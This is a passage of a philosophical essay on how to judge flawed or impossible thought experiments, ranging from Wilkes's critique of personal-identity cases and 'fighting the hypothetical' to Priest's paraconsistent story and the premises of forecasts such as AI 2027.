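Wilkes held thought experiments to the standards of laboratory experiments. She thought they should have a definite purpose, change one factor, and keep everything else as it is in our world. In her view, the story of people who split like amoebae fails this test because we don't know how often people split, whether they can prevent it, or whether pregnant women can do it. We also don't know whether their world has marriage, or universities, which would be hard to run if they doubled in size every few days. She then asks who "we" are when we ask what we would say if this happened, a question Beck quotes in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*.

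She concludes with a dilemma, which Alfonso Muñoz-Corcuera sets out in *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017). Human biology rules out the splitting in the world as we know it, and if we picture it in some very different world, we don't know enough about that world to say anything.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Wilkes compares such cases to an iron bar floating on water. This is easy to picture but contradictory, because things float only if they are less dense than water, and iron is more than seven times denser. But the case is contradictory only if the bar keeps iron's density. Wilkes would say that a bar without that density would not be iron, and that creatures without our biology would not be human beings. That is a good objection to a theory about human beings. But philosophers use the amoeba story to ask about *persons*, and they disagree partly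 about whether a person must have human biology.

Simon Beck argues that Wilkes made two mistakes. First, she asked what people in the imagined world would say, when the aim is to find out what *we* already believe by applying our present concept to their story. Second, she treated thought experiments as evidence for a theory, when their real use is to refute one. If a theory says that being the same person requires having the same body, a single case in which we readily recognise the same person in a different body counts against it, even without details about universities.

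Wilkes's university becomes a problem only if splitting is common. If it had 20,000 students and one split once, it would gain only one student, but if every student split once a week, after 19 weeks it would have more students than there are people on Earth.

Nils-Frederic Wagner defends Wilkes by arguing that the concept of a person is tied to social practices, so we can't work out what we think about people who split without knowing how they live. For example, your split sister might also be married to your husband. Beck (2016) replies in *Reconsidering a transplant* that an author can simply specify a case without such complications, and that a thin description is enough as long as it hides no "deep impossibilities". This concedes quite a lot to Wilkes, since impossibilities are hardest to notice in thin descriptions.

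Muñoz-Corcuera thinks Beck misunderstood her. She wanted the background fixed so that readers could tell which change had produced their verdict, and they need to know this whether the story is used to refute a theory or to confirm one. Suppose a story removes a man's memories and readers still judge him to be the same man. Their verdict counts against a memory theory only if nothing else in the story, such as an unfamiliar custom, led them to it.

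His own defence starts from the idea that readers of a thought experiment build a *mental model* of the situation and inspect it. To answer Gendler's question of whether four elephants would fit in your neighbour's living room, you picture the room without its furniture, put in the elephants and look. A model of a person is useful only if the imagined situation resembles ours in the respects that allow us to apply the concept, and the closer the resemblance, the better the thought experiment. We learn almost nothing from a Martian that splits like an amoeba, because we don't know whether Martians have minds. A neighbour who loses his memory is an easy case, since that could happen tomorrow.

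He places a story by the philosopher Marya Schechtman between these. A toxin attacks people's livers and then their other organs, and doctors replace each organ with a clone. Eventually they move the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into a cloned body, and patients go home to their families and jobs. Muñoz-Corcuera thinks this society is enough like ours for us to trust our judgment that the patients survive. He is less convinced by a story of Beck's, in which a society performs the same operation but treats the body left behind as the original person and takes out a restraining order against the recipient of the cerebrum. It is unclear why they would operate if they believed that, and if they have no reason, readers may wonder whether they are rational enough to count as persons.

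He does not require the story to be scientifically possible. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler exchanging bodies without explaining how, and this doesn't matter because the exchange could happen by magic or by surgery. This seems the most useful of the three positions, since it directs criticism at particular gaps instead of the whole method. Its weakness is that we have to judge which resemblances matter before we know exactly what the concept of a person requires.

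### Poor experiments and biased judges

Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, compares thought experiments with laboratory experiments, as Wilkes did. A good experiment is *objective* (only the factor under study affects the result), *reliable* (repeating it gives the same result) and *valid* (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Meier argues that Parfit's trip to Mars is not objective because the machine changes much more than how people travel. A traveller could have the recording stored for a century before anyone builds the new body. Parents could meet children older than themselves, and it is unclear what would count as dying. He adds that such cases are also unreliable because people reach opposite verdicts on them, and that thought experimenters have nothing like the control groups laboratory scientists use to correct for this.

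Meier also finds a biological error in Parfit's version of the divided brain. The brainstem contains a network that keeps a person awake. Unlike the cerebrum, this network does not come in two halves, so dividing it would destroy it. Parfit had admitted that surgeons might never be able to divide the lower brain, but called the difficulty merely technical.

Meier seems to be right about the brainstem, but Parfit's argument doesn't require dividing it. The surgeon could transplant only the two hemispheres, into bodies that keep their own brainstems. An author can also stipulate that the machine on Earth keeps no recordings. Disagreement among readers is harder to remove, but it doesn't show that the premises are flawed. Causal and evidential decision theorists, for example, can agree on every probability in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

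A different criticism is that people's judgements about these cases contradict one another. In 1970, Bernard Williams suggested that if he described a procedure as an exchange of bodies, people would think they went wherever their memories and character went. But if he told them that someone would erase their memories and then hurt their current body, they would still expect to feel the pain. Many philosophers have taken this contradiction as a sign of bias.

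*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* tested the prediction online. In one story, doctors move your brain into a new body. In the other, they wipe all your memories and character from your brain to cure an infection, then give you painful injections. The experimenters varied whether the procedure worked and whether there was any pain, making eight versions. After they excluded just over half the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, 733 remained. In every version, a clear majority said they would survive or would feel the pain, even when nothing remained of their memories and character. In a second experiment, with 1,109 participants after exclusions, some were told that no stream of consciousness connected the person before the operation with the person after it. Most of them still said they would survive.

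These answers are consistent with one another, so they don't support the charge of bias, but they may support Wilkes. The experimenters suggest that people might believe in a featureless soul that continues whatever happens to body and mind. If so, participants supplied their own background assumption, and it largely determined their verdict.

### Fighting the hypothetical

People who object to the premises of a thought experiment often hear that they are "fighting the hypothetical". The phrase is common on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, where a user called TimS posted *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* in 2012. His main example concerns an American model criminal code, under which people cause a death knowingly only if they are aware that their action is practically certain to cause it. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, but he does not kill Charlie knowingly,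 because he sincerely believes that throwing salt over his shoulder will keep everyone safe. Someone might answer that no jury would believe Bob. That is probably true, but it doesn't address what "knowingly" means.

TimS says the same of people who would call the police in the trolley problem, in which you can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. He later clarified that people may sometimes change the subject, but should notice when they do and justify it.

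Scott Alexander had proposed a more demanding rule on the forum in 2009. According to LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world*, you should argue against an idea by assuming that every detail favours it. Suppose a doctor could kill a healthy traveller and save ten patients with his organs. If you object that the patients' bodies would reject the organs, Alexander asks you to suppose they would not. If you suggest that the patients draw lots, so that the loser's organs save the other nine, suppose only the traveller's organs are compatible. If you still think the doctor should not kill him, neither practical difficulty was your real reason.

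The rule helps expose excuses, but some hypotheticals are worth challenging. One commenter on TimS's post pointed out that people often build their conclusion into the case, and TimS agreed that dodging a loaded question can be right. Another commenter described a quiz that asked readers to be *certain* that the only way to save five children from a fire was to stab a fireman, so that he fell from his ladder and his body cushioned their jumps. Nobody could be certain of that, so a reader who refuses to stab the fireman may be responding to the doubt that the quiz told her to ignore. We would then learn little from her refusal about whether she would sacrifice one life for five.

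### Exactly the same, except for one thing

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives the best short defence of hypotheticals, in a passage that the economics blog EconLog reprinted in 2014. Most moral thought experiments have this form:

1. If theory T were true, it would be right to do A in situation S.
2. It would be wrong to do A in situation S.
3. Therefore T is false.

The argument is valid even if S never happens. Huemer argued against egoism, the theory that people should always do what is in their own interest. If egoism were true, he said, you should vaporise a homeless man who was blocking your way to work, provided you had a suitable ray gun and would lose nothing by using it.

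A reader, Daniel Kendrick, replied that you would have plenty to lose, since you might feel guilty or go to prison, and the man might one day be useful to you. Huemer can stipulate all of this away, but Kendrick argued that Huemer would then be describing a world exactly like ours except that killing the man is in your interest. That is contradictory because many other things would have to be different too, as they would in a world exactly like ours except that water freezes at 50°C.

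Kendrick is right about "exactly like ours", but Huemer does not need those words. He needs only one man with no friends, a street with no witnesses, and an egoist with little capacity for guilt. None of this requires a different economy or different laws of nature.

Huemer's own example of a useful hypothetical needs similar care. David Hume imagined that everyone's paper money doubled overnight and nothing else changed. People would be no richer, because there would be no more goods or labour than before, and sellers could double their prices. If "nothing else changed" meant that prices never changed afterwards, it would conflict with that conclusion, so it has to describe only the moment when people wake up.

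Kendrick also considered changing the world instead of the man, making resources so scarce that everyone had to kill to survive. In such a world, he thought, killing a competitor might be moral. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher warned about such cases in general. People developed their ethical concepts and principles for much less extreme conditions, so a supposition of extreme scarcity may remove what those concepts need to apply. Rescher compared this to sawing off the limb on which the supposition hangs. His warning applies even to stories that contain no contradiction. For example, we can describe a world in which nobody ever has anything to spare, but asking who is *generous* there probably would not teach us much about generosity.

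### When an objection is a sound reply

We can tell a sound objection from an evasion by repairing the faulty premise and checking whether the conclusion survives. Someone might object to the trolley problem that the bystander could call the police. If we add that the police are an hour away, the choice between one death and five remains, so the objection was an evasion. Someone who rejects Newcomb's problem because nobody could predict choices perfectly can be offered a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, and the arguments for taking one box and for taking both still conflict. But if we add a minimum manufacturing time to the story of ever-faster computers, it no longer follows that they reach infinite speed, so manufacturing time was a sound objection to that conclusion.

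Sometimes different ways of repairing a flawed premise lead to different answers. The thought experiment is then underspecified. The sensible response is to ask the author which version they meant, and this doesn't count as fighting the hypothetical.

Having the objector attempt the repair is usually fairest. One commenter on TimS's post habitually did this and found that the flaws were sometimes easy to fix without harming the original point. An objector who can fix the thought experiment in one sentence should do so and then answer the question.

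*Good and Real*, a book by Gary Drescher that *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes, distinguishes *invalidating* an argument, by finding a false premise or a bad step, from *countering* it, by giving another argument for the opposite conclusion. Invalidating an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. For example, showing that Searle's man could not answer at conversational speed does not show that the room understands Chinese. Countering an argument does not identify a flaw in it, so two people who only counter each other can argue forever.

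### Four ways out of a contradiction

When a contradiction does affect the conclusion, an author can drop a stipulation, drop a background assumption, narrow the conclusion, or reason on regardless.

Two short proofs by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, also in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, show how hard it can be to choose between the first two. Suppose that some fraction p/q, when squared, equals 2. Then

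p² = 2q².

The number 2 divides the left side of the equation an even number of times and the right side an odd number of times. Since the two sides are equal, the number of times 2 divides them is both even and odd. Now suppose instead that the square of some number i is −1. Then i is neither positive nor negative, because its square would be positive, and it is not zero, because its square would be zero.

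Gowers points out how similar the two arguments look. Yet in the first, mathematicians drop the supposition and conclude that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. In the second, they keep the supposition and drop the belief that every number is positive, negative or zero. Either response is logically possible in both cases, but a whole number that was both even and odd would ruin arithmetic, whereas the new numbers leave the old ones unchanged and turned out to be extremely useful.

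Writers of thought experiments can compare in the same way how much of the story each change would lose. When two people both continue one person's psychology, denying that there are two of them would remove the case under discussion, so most philosophers instead give up the assumption that anyone who continues your psychology is you. With a mind that thinks a million times faster in an ordinary laboratory, the smallest change is usually to drop the assumption that it gets a year's work done in each subjective year.

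Narrowing the conclusion is often the most honest way to repair the argument. A reader of the EconLog post noted that someone whose moral rule fails in an outlandish case can restrict it to cases we can expect to encounter. Counterexamples involving ray guns no longer refute the narrower rule, which remains just as useful in daily life. But its defender can no longer call it true everywhere or rely on it in new situations, such as a world with copied minds.

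### Reasoning on regardless

The logician Graham Priest thinks that people can sometimes accept a contradiction and carry on. In *Sylvan's Box*, Priest (1997) tells a story in which he visits the farmhouse of his late colleague Richard Sylvan to help sort Sylvan's papers. He finds a small cardboard box labelled "Impossible Object". It is completely empty, and it also has a wooden figurine fixed to its base. He checks this by touch, then shows the box to Sylvan's literary executor, Nick Griffin, and they discuss it late into the night. Fearing what would happen if the world found out, they bury the box at the farm, and Priest also drives away with it in his car.

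A short comprehension test follows, in which the answer to "Was the box empty?" is "Yes and no" and the answer to "Did anyone shoot it off to the moon?" is "No." In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the trip to the moon, but readers easily see that the trip isn't part of the story. Priest concludes that the story is coherent although inconsistent, and that readers must be using a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

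Such logics usually reject the last step of the standard proof, which goes from "the box is empty or it went to the moon" and "the box is not empty" to "it went to the moon". If the box is both empty and not empty, the first statement is true because the box is empty, so adding the second gives no reason to believe that the box went to the moon.

In *A consistent reading of Sylvan's Box*, Nolan argues that the story has an attractive consistent reading, which would make it a poor example. (The narrator might, for instance, be mistaken about what he saw.) Priest had said that anyone who reads it this way has missed the point. *Is Sylvan's Box a Threat to Classical Logic Norms?* holds that Priest's argument fails for a different reason, because standard logic is compatible with tools for reasoning about impossible situations, such as *impossible worlds*. An impossible world is a description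 of how things could not be, in which some logical law fails but not everything is true.

Priest's story seems to show that people can follow an inconsistent plot, but it is less clear that they could learn anything about the real world by doing so. Readers confine the contradiction to the box because Priest never asks what happens when somebody weighs it. If ordinary physics holds, the scales both do and do not register the figurine, and anyone who reads them acquires contradictory beliefs. Somebody has to decide how far the contradiction spreads, and a different decision would give a different story.

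Philosophers have a related dispute about conditionals with impossible antecedents, or *counterpossibles*. On the standard account, which David Lewis helped develop, "if A were true, C would be true" means roughly that C is true in the possible situations most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so the conditional counts as true whatever C is. For example, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible with ruler and compass. On the standard account, it is true both that sick children in South America at the time would not have cared if he had succeeded and that they would have cared.

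Critics find this absurd and use impossible worlds to make the second conditional false. Timothy Williamson, who defends the standard account, replies that it seems false only because we rely on a rule of thumb that works only when the antecedent is possible.

The dispute affects what we can say about a predictor and an avoider who both finish calculating, when each needs to do more calculating than the other. On the standard account, it is true both that the predictor would be right and that he would be wrong, so neither statement helps us. On the rival account, only one might be true, but we would first have to say which impossible situations are most like ours, and there is no basis in the story for deciding that. Either way, it is safest to use a contradictory premise as Galileo used his tied stones, reasoning from it only until we can reject something.

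### The same story put to three uses

Suppose a company copies the mind of its best lawyer, has the copy work for a week, and then deletes it while it begs to go on living. How much a flaw in this story matters depends on what the author is using the story for.

The thought experiment could test the moral principle that companies may delete any software they own. If that principle is supposed to hold everywhere, the case only has to be possible. Practical objections, such as the price of computers, are irrelevant because they can be stipulated away. A contradiction would still ruin the test, because a situation that cannot occur is not an exception to the principle.

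We could also use the story to analyse a concept, for example by asking whether the copy is the same employee as the original. The story then has to keep whatever makes someone an employee, such as contracts, wages and a fixed place in the company. If the company copied and deleted all its staff every hour, the story might still be consistent, but Rescher's warning would apply, and we might no longer know what "employee" meant.

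If an author uses the story to forecast lawyers' pay in ten years, much more has to be true. Somebody must be able to copy a mind and run the copy cheaply, courts must accept its work, clients must want it, and the law must allow all this. Suppose that each of these five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all of them are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

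or about one in three. If any of the premises contradict one another, the chance is zero, however likely each looks on its own.

Alexander's technique therefore has the opposite effect in forecasting. Stipulating that the organs are compatible removes a distraction from a moral argument without weakening it. But in a forecast, every stipulation that removes an obstacle is another thing that has to come true, so it can only lower the chance that the story will happen as told. The background assumptions also have to come true, including unstated ones. A forecaster who doesn't mention the price of chips has still assumed something about it, while a moral philosopher can leave it out because the verdict doesn't depend on it.

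A forecast can still hold if its conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty figure. The summary of the compute forecast for *AI 2027* required more computing than the chips could deliver, but cutting the number of copies by a quarter would remove that conflict. The forecast of rapid progress is hardly affected if it requires only some hundreds of thousands of fast researchers. If it requires the full million, the forecaster has to explain why we should expect more chips or more efficient software by the stated date.
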